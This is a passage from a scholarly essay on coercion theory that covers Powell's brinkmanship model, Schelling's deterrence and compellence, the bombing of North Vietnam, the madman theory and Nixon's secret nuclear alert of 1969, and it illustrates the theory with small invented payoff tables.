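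Suppose winning is worth 10 to a state, yielding 0 and disaster −100. If the state could win by running a total risk *r* of disaster, its expected payoff would be 10(1 − *r*) − 100*r*, or 10 − 110*r*. This is better than yielding if *r* is below 10/110, or about 9 per cent. Powell calls this maximum the state's resolve. It rises as winning becomes more valuable or yielding becomes worse. If yielding were worth −10, perhaps because the state's leader had staked his reputation on standing firm, its resolve would double to 20/110, or about 18 per cent.

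Small risks add up quickly. The next table divides the crisis into rounds, each with a 2 per cent chance of disaster, and shows what the state can expect if its opponent gives up at the end of a given round.

| The opponent yields after | Total risk | Expected payoff from holding on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 2.0% | 7.8 |
| 2 rounds | 4.0% | 5.6 |
| 3 rounds | 5.9% | 3.5 |
| 4 rounds | 7.8% | 1.5 |
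| 5 rounds | 9.6% | -0.6 |

A state that knew its opponent would last five rounds would yield at once. But the limit applies only to future risks. If the state has come through four rounds unharmed and is sure that one more will bring victory, it faces a risk of only 2 per cent, and holding on is again worth 7.8. A state can therefore run a total risk that it would have rejected at the start, without ever making a decision that was foolish at the time.

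If both states know which of them has more resolve, there is no crisis. The less resolute state knows that the other will outlast it, so it gains nothing by starting and gives way before either has run any risk. Powell compares the contest to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays the second-highest bid. The states bid in risk, and both run the danger up to the point where the less resolute one quits, so a state that is certain to lose has no reason to bid.

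Crises happen because neither side knows the other's limit, so each may believe that the other will probably give in first. Consider a state that is considering staying for one more round and then quitting. Staying carries a 2 per cent chance of losing 100 points, an average loss of 2. The state wins 10 points if both sides survive the round and the opponent then yields. Staying is therefore worthwhile only if the state sees at least a 20 per cent chance that the opponent will yield in that round. Each state also learns as the crisis goes on, because opponents with little resolve leave early and one that remains is probably tougher than it first seemed.

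States usually stop far short of their resolve, the greatest risk of disaster they would accept. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. Running more risk would improve its chance of winning without making victory certain, and the extra danger would outweigh the improvement. The risk of disaster is greatest when it is least clear which side has more resolve, and it falls when one side seems plainly stronger. A state with a reputation for toughness can hold out longer, and its opponent will quit sooner.

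Powell published this version during an argument over whether the United States should build a national missile defence. With the numbers above, a defence that halved the expected damage from a disaster would raise a state's resolve from about 9 per cent to about 17 per cent. Its opponent would be more likely to back down, but the state would also push harder because it would have less to fear from each step. Powell concluded that unless the defence was extremely effective, it would probably make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely, even if American leaders did not overestimate its effectiveness.

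Other models give different answers about who wins. In an earlier one, *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, the state with more resolve may lose, greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail, and clearing up misperceptions can make a crisis more dangerous. Powell later included the possibility that using more military force also means running more risk. In that model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, from 2025, treats a conventional war over a disputed asset as the source of the danger. In all of these models, states can put pressure on each other through a shared risk, but predictions about which side will give way are much less robust.

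### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy could hardly threaten to start a nuclear war over them, so he ordered a naval blockade. Pauly and McDermott, two political scientists who reexamined the theory of brinkmanship in 2023, describe how the blockade put pressure on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, by creating a risk that someone would open fire.

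Many things then happened that neither leader had ordered. A confused American pilot flew a U-2 spy plane into Soviet airspace. At almost the same time, Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. There were also several false warnings of missile attacks. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

According to Powell, the historian Marc Trachtenberg concluded that leading American officials believed nuclear war could come without either side coldly deciding to start one. They accepted some risk of it and deliberately used that risk to influence what the Soviet Union could do. Schelling had described something close to this two years before the crisis.

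Trachtenberg thought the theory implied that statesmen would be eager to outbid each other in taking risks. Richard Betts, who wrote a study of nuclear crises, similarly called it a "risk-maximizing approach". Both found leaders who were much more cautious than that. Powell replies that his model implies such caution, since a state in it never wants more danger and holds on only because giving in seems worse. His reply seems right about the model, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both bold and reluctant leaders can fit it.

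The crisis is weaker evidence that the shared risk caused Khrushchev to give way. Trachtenberg's conclusions are about American officials, and Khrushchev also received a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a private one that it would remove its missiles from Turkey. In Powell's terms, those promises made yielding less bad for Khrushchev, which would have lowered the risk at which he was willing to quit. Fear and the concessions both gave him reason to yield, and one case can't show how much each contributed.

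### Whether leaders really lose control

The theory works only if governments can be drawn into war against their will. Trachtenberg came to doubt this. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) recounts his argument, made in an article of 1990–91, that the idea of inadvertent war depends to an extraordinary degree on one reading of the outbreak of the First World War. According to that reading, military plans carried the statesmen of July 1914 into a war they could no longer stop. Trachtenberg found almost no evidence for it. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, could still have acted but chose not to, which Trachtenberg called an "abdication of control" rather than a loss of it.

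Other scholars dispute his account of 1914. Even if he is right, a defender of brinkmanship has two replies. First, a threat's effect depends on what the target believes, and the officials of 1962 did believe that war could come without a decision. But if that belief rests on bad history, leaders who learn better may stop being afraid, and the threat will lose its force. Second, a leader who gives up trying to prevent a war is no safer to face than one who can no longer prevent it, because his opponent can't count on either to stop.

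Pauly and McDermott make a more theoretical objection by applying backward induction again. An accident, such as a collision between two aircraft, leads to nuclear war only if a leader then orders a launch or has built a machine that retaliates by itself. A perfectly rational leader would never give an order that meant his own country's destruction, so an opponent who knew this would have nothing worse to fear than the collision. Pauly and McDermott therefore replace Schelling's slope with a series of ledges, where a climber who falls lands on the next ledge, hurt but still able to choose whether to jump.

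Pauly and McDermott conclude that the danger comes from the people who make the choices. Leaders differ in how well they control themselves after a humiliation or an attack, and the desire for revenge can be very strong. Experiments in psychology suggest that angry people take more risks and are more confident of winning, whereas frightened people become more cautious. A leader may also lose control of other people. A local commander might use a weapon without permission, or a government might unknowingly cross a line that its enemy considers intolerable. On this account, a leader can keep the power to decide and still make a believable threat, because neither he nor his opponent can be sure what he will do. Pauly and McDermott distinguish this from a strategy of seeming mad, since ordinary emotions are enough to create this uncertainty.

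The criticism that Schelling left human beings out goes too far. He listed panic, madness and mischief among the ways a war could start, along with mistakes about the enemy's intentions. He also described government as an imperfect system in which a hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room, and he mentioned the emotional limits of people under pressure. But he didn't ask how those limits differ from one leader to another, and the psychological work adds something there.

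Powell's arithmetic is much the same whether a 2 per cent risk comes from a faulty radar or a president's temper, but the source matters more to his assumption that each state's payoffs stay fixed throughout the crisis. Under that assumption, a state with a limit of 9 per cent still has that limit after someone has killed one of its pilots. Powell says he keeps the payoffs fixed because the game would otherwise be much harder to analyse. If anger makes yielding feel worse, the limit rises during the crisis, possibly on both sides at once. A state that had correctly worked out at the start how long its opponent would last could then be badly wrong a few days later.

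Some scholars doubt that threats of this kind matter much. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser write of a "brinkmanship myth", because leaders in real crises generally try to keep control rather than give it up. In the discussion that Hymans and colleagues published, Joshua Rovner suggests that such threats may neither win concessions nor cause wars. Janice Gross Stein points to the war in Ukraine, where the United States made no nuclear threats in response to Russia's but warned that it would answer the use of a tactical nuclear weapon with a severe conventional attack. The warning was meant to make the consequences clearer, the opposite of what Schelling's theory would recommend to a state looking for leverage. Pauly and McDermott reply that Rovner may be right in principle but that the overall effect is still unclear. They also allow that luck may have played a larger part in Ukraine than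 anyone would like to admit.

The two sides would probably disagree about what makes a crisis safer. Pauly and McDermott recommend hotlines, more checks on launch orders and an end to procedures for launching missiles as soon as a warning arrives. If Schelling is right, whatever reduces the danger also weakens the threats that depend on it. Powell cites a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff that the total risk states run in this kind of contest does not depend on how quickly a crisis becomes dangerous, because they hold out longer when the danger grows more slowly. But the result assumes that leaders keep calculating to the end, and more time to think may be most useful to leaders who have stopped doing so.

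## Deterring and compelling, 1966 to 1970

In the running example, the target loses 3 by complying, whether that means dropping a plan to invade a province or handing one over. In his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argued that these demands are very different. Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from doing something he has not yet done. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act, stop or give something up. English had no counterpart to "deterrence" as it had "offence" for "defence".

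### Brute force

Both kinds of threat differ from brute force. An army strong enough to take a province doesn't have to persuade anyone to hand it over, so the defenders' wishes matter only if they affect how hard they fight. Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's opening chapter, that forcible action works against weeds and floods as well as armies. A threat works only on someone who has something to lose and can still choose, so a driver gains nothing by threatening to collide with an unmanned vehicle.

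Force alone can achieve only what needs no cooperation. A policeman can knock a man unconscious, but to make the man walk to jail, he needs a painful hold that he relaxes as long as the man keeps walking. Prisons can confine criminals by force or deter people from crime by threat. Having many criminals behind bars is a sign of success at confinement but of failure at deterrence.

Opposing armies can cancel each other out, but one side's suffering does not reduce the other's. Two countries may therefore each be able to devastate the other even though neither can defend itself. Schelling thought the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly in this position. Killing a hundred million Russians would not stop a Soviet attack already under way, but the prospect of it might prevent one.

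The same bomb can coerce one person and be brute force against another. In 1940 German bombs might have coerced Londoners by frightening them into staying away from work. Churchill was in no danger of giving in over a few casualties, but he had to worry about the lost work, so for him the bombs were brute force. Soldiers often dislike this way of thinking. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, observes that few officers regard killing and dying as just a form of communication.

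### Who has to move, and by when

Schelling considered the main difference between deterrent and compellent threats to be who has to make the first move. A deterrer can lay a minefield and wait, but a compeller usually has to start something and keep it going until the target acts. For example, a driver who parks across a road has made a deterrent threat, because any collision is now up to the other driver. To compel the parked driver to move, the other driver has to approach too fast to stop, while leaving him enough time to start his engine.

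A compeller often has to begin the punishment to show that he means it, which limits him to punishments he can bear for as long as the target takes to give in. A deterrer who sets a tripwire can threaten a disaster out of all proportion to what he is protecting, because nothing happens if the threat works. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to find out where some money is hidden. The captive keeps quiet and the mate laughs, because the pirates can't learn where the money is if they kill him.

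Suppose the threatener in the example spreads its punishment over time, and each week of pressure lowers its payoff by 0.2 and the target's by 1. The target should comply at once if it expects more than three weeks of pressure. The threatener stands to gain 5, so it could sustain up to 25 weeks if it were sure of eventually winning. The outcome then depends largely on how long each side expects the other to last.

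A deterrer can wait indefinitely and hopes never to have to act. In Schelling's view, a compeller has to set a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. The deadline must give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it doesn't need to. The punishment must also fit the timetable of the demand. Schelling's example of a mismatch is a six-week bombing campaign that is supposed to end once guerrillas have been quiet for six months.

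Governments seem to find deadlines less necessary than he did. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) describes a collection of 210 cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened military force. The threats rarely came with an explicit deadline, because leaders like to keep their options open, though some implied one. This does not show whether a deadline makes a threat more effective.

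### What the target has to do

"Stop where you are" is a clearer demand than "go back", which doesn't specify how far. The Western garrison in Berlin left little doubt about what it would resist. If Western troops had marched to relieve Budapest during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, the Soviet government would have had to guess whether they would stop at the city, at the Hungarian border or somewhere beyond it.

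Schelling therefore recommended linking the pressure to the demand. If Soviet fighters harass an airline's planes on the way to Berlin, the airline can guess that it should stop flying there. If they harass its planes over the Pacific and announce that the reason is Berlin, the airline may wonder what else they want. Demands for results are vaguer still. A government given foreign aid on condition of reducing corruption may try and fail, or may succeed by luck without trying.

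Giving in to a compellent threat is also harder to hide than giving in to a deterrent one. The Soviet Union could always say that it had never meant to invade Western Europe, but nobody would have believed that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. Schelling showed how easily a withdrawal looks like submission by noting that many people suspected the later removal of American missiles from Turkey was part of a bargain. Robert Kennedy's memoir confirmed this suspicion in 1969, when it revealed the private promise to remove them.

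The assurance is also harder to believe when a threat is meant to compel rather than deter. A target told to stay behind a line has more reason to think it is safe there with each day that nobody shoots at it. A state told to retreat a mile can't know that it won't then be told to retreat another.

The earlier calculation of the critical risk can include these difficulties. The additional losses below are invented, and the target still loses 10 if punished.

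| The target's situation | Expected loss from complying | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is lost but the concession | 3 | 0.30 |
| Giving in is also humiliating, which costs another 2 | 5 | 0.50 |
| There is an even chance of a second demand, which it would also meet | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| There is a 20 per cent chance of punishment despite complying | 5 | 0.50 |
| All three problems at once | 8.5 | 0.85 |

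A threatener that needed to make punishment only 30 per cent likely now has to make it 85 per cent likely. The target may also think punishment less likely when the threatener has to move first, because the threatener can still decide not to start.

Later scholars added further reasons why compellence is harder than deterrence. Sechser cites an argument by Barry Posen that giving in to compellence, unlike giving in to deterrence, invites further demands. Other scholars start from the finding that people resist losing what they already have more strongly than they pursue gains.

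Schelling derived all of these predictions from the structure of threats and illustrated them with cases, but he didn't count successes and failures. He also warned against pushing the contrast between passive deterrence and active compellence too far. A defender whose threat nobody believed may still fight back in the hope of making the invasion too painful for the attacker to continue, and once war has begun the two kinds of threat can become indistinguishable.

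According to Military Strategy Magazine, critics had begun by the 1980s to doubt that compellence must be harder than deterrence just because it is more active. The question is difficult to settle because when deterrence succeeds, the target does not act, and it might not have acted without the threat either. Researchers also neglected compellence. Sechser searched political science journals from 1960 to 2006 and found 152 articles on security with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title and four with "compellence" or "compellent".

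### Whose status quo?

A deterrent threat is meant to preserve the status quo and a compellent threat is meant to change it, so the distinction is clear only when both sides agree on what the status quo is. Political scientists ran into this problem when they tried to count cases. In the 1980s Paul Huth and Bruce Russett compiled a list of crises in which one state had tried to prevent an attack on another. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the list and disputed much of it.

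One of their objections concerned American threats against China in the 1950s. Americans thought they were deterring an attack on Taiwan. As Sechser reports the argument, the Chinese government saw the same threats as compellent, because they were meant to make it accept an unnatural division of its country. Lebow and Stein took a similar view of Panama, which broke away from Colombia in 1903 under American protection. Colombia only had to refrain from invading, but it would lose a province if it did.

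In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein (1990) listed eight cases in which the supposed defender had really tried to compel, and judged five of them successful. Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, denied confusing deterrence with compellence. They replied that at least four of the eight cases also involved deterrence, and that in another, the Laotian crisis of 1961, the United States had made no military threat against the Soviet Union. They used "attacker" to mean only the state that made the first military move or verbal threat, whoever was in the right. They had excluded some cases in which the defender made its threat only after 200 to 250 people had died, because they considered it to be trying to compel by then.

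Fearon (2002) argues in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that removing crises in which one side's threat was hard to believe should raise the failure rate among those that remain, making deterrence appear less successful. He argues that Lebow and Stein had in essence removed such crises.

Sechser classifies threats by the physical situation when they are made, which avoids the question of who is in the right. If the target would have to change that situation to comply, the threat is compellent. In 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States not to send its troops into North Korea. Some scholars call this compellence because Washington had already approved the advance, but the troops had not yet entered, so Sechser does not count it as compellent. By the same rule, the threats over Taiwan were deterrent.

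Sechser's rule makes the counting consistent, and it fits Schelling's points about first moves and deadlines well, since Colombia did not have to do anything by a certain date. The rule fits the arguments about loss and humiliation less well, because these depend on what the target believes is rightfully its own. A Colombian government that still considered Panama its province might have resented an order to stay out as much as an order to leave. If those arguments are right, some threats the rule counts as deterrence should be as hard to make work as compellent threats.

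### Seizing first and threatening afterwards

A state can also change the status quo before it makes any threat. If it wants an island, it can demand that the owner hand the island over, which is compellence. Or it can land troops, creating a fait accompli, and threaten to fight anyone who tries to remove them. The owner then has to make the first move, choose the moment and risk starting a war.

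In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet (Imia in Greek, Kardak in Turkish) and warning each other to give up their claims. Sechser classifies these warnings as deterrence because the state issuing each one had already taken what it wanted, and the other could comply by doing nothing.

Seizure can make the threat easier to believe as well. In the running example, punishing a refusal costs the threatener 2 and gets it nothing. Once it holds the prize, though, fighting may allow it to keep something worth 5. Even if fighting still costs 2, this is better than giving the prize back as long as it has more than a 40 per cent chance of holding on. The threat has become what Schelling called a warning, and the threatener no longer needs to bind itself. (It does have to get there first, and the owner may fight at once.)

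The original owner then faces all the difficulties of compelling. In 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against the wishes of their allies and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman didn't want to fight an ally, so, as Schelling tells it, he informed Charles de Gaulle, the French leader, that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The French depended completely on those supplies, and they withdrew.

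Cutting off supplies hurts little on the first day and not much more on the second, so there is no single moment at which the victim has to fight back or the threatener has to face causing a disaster. Schelling saw blockades as a way around some of the dangers of compellence. Kennedy used one in 1962, when the Soviet missiles were already in Cuba and could simply stay there unless he acted. (Lebow and Stein note that one Soviet purpose in putting them there was to deter an American invasion.)

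An intruder can also take what it wants in small steps. Schelling credits the invention of these "salami tactics" to children. A child told not to go into the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

### Bombing North Vietnam

The United States wanted North Vietnam to stop guiding and supplying the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency in South Vietnam. American officials began with warnings in 1964 and turned to a sustained bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, in 1965. They planned to increase the pressure step by step until the government in Hanoi gave in, but it did not.

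In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg (1970) asked why this had failed when similar methods seemed to have worked in Cuba. He had taken part in both episodes and studied them. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, had favoured the blockade of Cuba as a limited pressure that he could increase if necessary. The service chiefs wanted a large air attack, and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson thought that nothing less would work. When Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, Acheson attributed this to luck. Two years later, over Vietnam, McNamara again argued for gradual pressure and the service chiefs for a sudden blow. Ellsberg suspected that officials now discounted warnings that gradual pressure would fail.

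He found that the two cases differed in almost everything that had made the threat over Cuba work.

| | Cuba, 1962 | North Vietnam, 1964–65 |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States wanted stopped or removed | Missiles | The movement of fighters and supplies, and radio contact with the guerrillas |
| What American force could do by itself | Destroy the missiles quickly, or so officials believed | Punish the North, but not end infiltration or eliminate the communist organisation |
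| What giving in would cost the other side | Less than the survival of its government | A struggle that its leaders considered vital |
| How the American public saw the stakes | As a direct threat to American lives | As nothing comparable |

In the earlier example of weekly pressure, the target gave in if it expected more than three weeks of pressure, because it would lose only 3 by complying. If it would lose 30, it would hold out unless it expected more than 30 weeks. A threatener with only 5 to gain would not continue beyond 25 weeks, and a target that knew this would wait. Ellsberg used the terms of his 1959 lecture to explain that North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher than the Soviet Union's had been, that the risk it saw was much lower, and that the United States could do very little about either.

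American politics made the threats harder to believe. President Johnson and his secretary of state warned in February 1964 that those directing the insurgency from outside were playing a dangerous game, and the administration repeated the warning privately to Hanoi that summer. But Johnson was running for re-election against Barry Goldwater, who favored bombing, and was winning votes by implying that he would not send Americans to fight in Asia. When guerrillas attacked American planes at Bien Hoa and American officers' quarters in Saigon, he did not retaliate. Ellsberg thought the North Vietnamese concluded that American voters did not want to fight in Asia. Schelling had suggested in 1956 that a government could use public statements to make it harder to back down, but Johnson's campaign made it harder for him to carry out his threats.

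The administration never told Hanoi exactly what it wanted, either. Schelling, writing soon after the bombing began, offered the charitable explanation that a government can give in to vague demands with less embarrassment. He also suggested that Washington might not know what to ask for, since it was unclear how much control Hanoi had over the Viet Cong. Ellsberg, who was inside the government, said officials had drawn up specific demands but didn't want to commit themselves to things they might later have to bargain away. Advisers with quite different aims could also support the plan, which one official called "progressive squeeze-and-talk", because nobody had said what the talk would be about.

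Some officials said afterwards that the bombing was meant to steady the government in Saigon as well as to coerce Hanoi, and that coercion had not been the main purpose. Ellsberg compared this to an arsonist who says he only wanted to toast marshmallows.

Ellsberg did not think a sudden, massive attack would have worked better. Intelligence analysts thought Hanoi might make concessions if it faced extreme destruction, sustained or at least very likely, or if lesser bombing was combined with certainty that American troops would block a communist victory in the South indefinitely. Hanoi had good reason to doubt that American voters would tolerate either for long. The failure therefore does not show that graduated pressure is worse than a massive attack, and it is only one case. Ellsberg also judged the policy harshly, calling it "a rotten idea", and he was inferring the views of North Vietnam's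 leaders from outside. According to Military Strategy Magazine, it is still unclear why the bombing failed to make Hanoi negotiate.

Writers disagree about how much the strategists were to blame. Schelling advised John McNaughton, the Pentagon official who named the "squeeze-and-talk" option, but his biographer contests the claim that he helped design the bombing. Ellsberg doubted that anyone had applied the theory deliberately, since officials had proposed coercing the North as early as 1961. He still considered the campaign a fair test of the theory, because the theorists and the officials shared assumptions. He thought Schelling and Herman Kahn wrote about conflict as a duel between a president and a single opponent, and ignored the politics on both sides.

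This criticism is only partly fair to Schelling, who had warned in 1966 that coercing a government is different from coercing a person. He wrote that Hitler could not be coerced but some of his generals could, and that Japan's surrender in 1945 had required a shift of power inside its government. But he was discussing the target of a threat, while Ellsberg's evidence is mostly about the threatener, whose own divisions kept it from making a clear demand or a believable threat.

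Schelling later gave a different explanation. In a remark quoted in Military Strategy Magazine, he said the Americans had wanted to convince the Viet Cong that they could tolerate more pain, "but they weren't rational". On Ellsberg's account, the leaders in Hanoi were rational. They cared more about the outcome than the Americans did and expected American voters to tire of the war first.

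## The madman strategy, 1959 to 2026

If Schelling was right that the Viet Cong weren't rational, their irrationality had protected them from American pressure. He had noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* that threats often fail to control madmen, just as they fail to control small children who can't understand them or can't stop themselves. He added that patients in mental hospitals sometimes seem to cultivate a disregard for their own safety. This makes them harder to discipline, and it makes a patient's threat to cut his arm unless he gets his way easy to believe.

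Irrationality can therefore help either side. Ellsberg concentrated on the threatener in "The Political Uses of Madness", a lecture he gave in Boston on 26 March 1959, sixteen days after his lecture on critical risk. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, reports Ellsberg's argument that when war would be very costly, a blackmailer does better if he is "convincingly mad". He might be so unpredictable that his opponents think him "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he might be perfectly predictable but have unusual preferences, such as not minding war or refusing to settle for less than total victory.

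Ellsberg's example was Hitler. Ellsberg thought Hitler relied on seeming unpredictable when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and on his unusual preferences when he demanded the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, in 1938. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time on another lecture in the series, in which Ellsberg said that the decision to abandon Czechoslovakia had depended on Hitler's determination to carry out his threat of a world war. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant his theory as a warning about how America's enemies might behave. He wrote in his memoirs that he had never expected it to appeal to an American leader.

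Herman Kahn popularised the phrase "rationality of irrationality" in the early 1960s, but it conflates two tactics. In his version of Chicken, the driver who throws away his steering wheel has also arrived drunk and in dark glasses. Throwing away the wheel is a commitment that a sober driver could also make. A drunk driver who keeps his wheel can still swerve, but his opponent can't count on him to do so.

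### Which kinds of madness help

A leader may look mad because he has misread his own payoffs. Suppose the threatener in the running example wrongly expects a short, easy war and thinks its payoff from punishing a refusal would be 1, when it is actually -2. It will then punish any refusal, so a target that knows this complies. But the target would also like to correct the mistake, perhaps by showing the threatener how well it can fight.

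Evidence of that sort won't change an extreme preference. If a threatener cares so much about a province that it really would gain 1 by fighting for it, then it is rational in the game theorist's sense, and its threat is what Schelling called a warning.

The target of an unpredictable threatener faces a chance of punishment instead of a certainty. The same is true when the threatener loses its self-control and may punish in a rage even if it knows that doing so is a mistake.

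Any of these conditions can push the chance of punishment after a refusal above the critical risk of 30 per cent. They differ in what happens to a target that complies. The target gives in only if refusing raises its risk of punishment by more than 30 percentage points. The probabilities below are invented.

| What the target believes about the threatener | Chance of punishment if the target refuses | Chance if it complies | What the target does |
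|---|---|---|---|
| It is rational and has ordinary payoffs | 0% | 0% | Refuses |
| It wrongly expects to gain by punishing a refusal | 100% | 0% | Complies |
| It would gladly fight over this one issue | 100% | 0% | Complies |
| It enjoys punishing, whatever the target does | 100% | 100% | Refuses |
| It acts at random | 40% | 40% | Refuses |
| It loses its temper when someone defies it | 40% | 5% | Complies |
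| It loses its temper for no visible reason | 40% | 20% | Refuses |

Ellsberg's remark about the 1 per cent chance has this problem. A 1 per cent chance of nuclear war can be enough to deter, but a leader who is 1 per cent likely to do *anything* is also 1 per cent likely to attack a country that has just met his demands.

McManus similarly distinguishes "situational" madness, which applies only to certain issues or follows a provocation, from "dispositional" madness, which affects everything the leader does. She expects extreme preferences about a single issue to help a threatener most, a temper that flares only under provocation to help somewhat, and both kinds of dispositional madness to do harm. A leader who always wants more is a particular problem, because the target has to think about the next demand. If the target expects four demands in all and would lose 3 by meeting each one, it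 would lose 12 by giving in, so it would do better to take a punishment of 10 now.

British officials' views of Hitler in 1938 fit this account. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, complained in early September that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad". But after meeting Hitler, he told his cabinet he had seen no signs of insanity. McManus concludes that key officials thought Hitler had extreme preferences and believed, or at least hoped, that these extended only to uniting the Germans. They let him have the Sudetenland. In March 1939 he occupied Prague, where few Germans lived, and Britain promised to defend Poland. Hitler's threats were probably more believable by then, but the British government had much less reason to think another concession would satisfy him. McManus warns that other things also affected the outcome, so the case illustrates her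 theory without proving it.

### Pretending to be mad

A sane leader might hope to benefit from pretending to be mad. McManus describes a bargaining model by Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo in which one player may be crazy, meaning he makes unreasonable offers and always chooses the most aggressive option. Acharya and Grillo found that a rational player can sometimes do better by pretending to be crazy.

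But the pretence works only if few people use it. Suppose that 10 per cent of threateners are mad, always punish a refusal and always spare a target that complies. They all behave wildly beforehand, and some sane threateners, who would never punish, imitate them. If one in five sane threateners does so, a wild-looking threatener is really mad with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 per cent, and the target complies. If half do so, the probability falls to 18 per cent and the target refuses. The pretence stops working once more than about 26 per cent of sane threateners use it. A leader who openly praises the tactic also gives his opponents reason to suspect that he is acting.

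Opponents may also interpret the same behaviour differently. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in an essay for the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, point out that South Korea's president took North Korea's aggressive behaviour as evidence that Kim Jong-un's mental state was "uncontrollable". Others drew the opposite conclusion.

### Nixon and the alert of October 1969

Richard Nixon, who had been Eisenhower's vice president, believed that nuclear threats could change an enemy's conduct. Eisenhower said he had ended the Korean War in 1953 by warning China, through the Indian prime minister, that the United States would use nuclear weapons. In the documents accompanying their book *Nixon's Nuclear Specter*, Burr and Kimball (2015) report that in 1965 a State Department official looked for evidence of that warning and found nothing so specific. They think the hints the administration did give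 were probably not critical in ending the war.

H. R. Haldeman, who became Nixon's chief of staff, described the plan for Vietnam in a 1978 memoir. He recalled Nixon saying, "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob." The North Vietnamese would hear that Nixon was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that their leader, Ho Chi Minh, would then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

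This is one aide's memory of a conversation ten years earlier, but a 1972 memorandum that Burr and Kimball published supports it. In the memorandum, Kissinger tells a Defense Department official that Nixon wanted the other side to "think we might be 'crazy'" and might go much further. Nixon may not have got the idea from the strategists. Ellsberg, at least, did not believe his lecture had influenced Nixon.

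Nixon and Kissinger first tried a bluff in the spring of 1969. The navy practised laying mines so that North Vietnam would expect a blockade of its main port, but this had no effect. They then warned Hanoi of "measures of great consequence and force" unless it responded to their terms by 1 November. Staff officers prepared a plan, code-named Duck Hook, to mine the harbours and bomb the North. In October Nixon dropped the plan, partly because of the antiwar protests due that autumn, and ordered a secret nuclear alert instead.

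The alert lasted from 13 to 30 October. Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, describe how the United States put its nuclear bombers on higher alert, sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could and moved warships in waters from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan. Towards the end, bombers carrying nuclear weapons were ordered to circle over eastern Alaska. The commanders in charge didn't know the purpose of the alert. In his diary for 17 October, Haldeman wrote that Kissinger had told him about "signal-type activity" around the world, meant to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. Nixon seems to have hoped that a worried Soviet government would press Hanoi to be more cooperative.

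The Pentagon had to choose measures that the Soviets would notice without alarm and that the American public and U.S. allies would not notice at all. Because the exercise was so carefully planned, it was poor evidence that the president was mad.

Soviet ships noticed American movements in the Gulf of Aden. *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2020) cites later interviews in which Soviet policymakers said they had seen the changes but had no idea what they meant. Neither Moscow nor Hanoi changed its position. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggests two other possible reasons, that the Soviets did not care or that they had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon believed.

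The signal also changed on its way down the chain of command. Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003) treats the operation as a test of the madman theory and describes how officials fought some of the president's orders, ignored others and often carried them out only in part. Military commanders carried out other orders more vigorously when this suited their organisations. Seitz and Talmadge cite several safety lapses from the same research, including a near-accident with a nuclear-armed B-52. Nixon had therefore created a real risk of disaster, as in brinkmanship, but it put no pressure on the Soviets because they didn't know they could end it by helping him over Vietnam.

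Some historians doubt that the alert had this purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that the State Department's historians couldn't give a definitive account despite full access to the classified record, and it therefore calls the Vietnam interpretation "unproven and uncertain". Burr and Kimball still held to that interpretation in 2015, after interviews and further archival research. The diary entry is good evidence that Kissinger saw the alert as a signal about Vietnam, but it doesn't show whether Nixon wanted to seem mad or just very determined. Kissinger didn't clarify this much when he discussed the alert over lunch more than 35 years later, telling Suri that "something had to be done" (*Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*).

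### Leaders with a reputation for madness

Nixon's alert was a single, badly transmitted signal, so it is weak evidence about madness in general. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2021) tested the madman idea on many leaders, using news reports to measure each one's reputation for madness. She found that she had miscoded the states' relative military power, so the figures below come from her 2020 correction. The percentages are rough conversions of her statistical estimates for an average case.

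She first asked whether other states leave such leaders alone. Each of her 62,384 observations pairs two leaders in a given year. In about 0.7 per cent of them, the first leader's state started a militarised dispute by threatening, displaying or using force against the second leader's state. A strong reputation for madness in the second leader raised the chance of a dispute from about 0.7 per cent to about 6 per cent, and a slight one raised it to about 1.1 per cent, whereas the madman theory predicts that such a reputation should lower it. The result for strong reputations held when she changed the sample and the way she measured madness.

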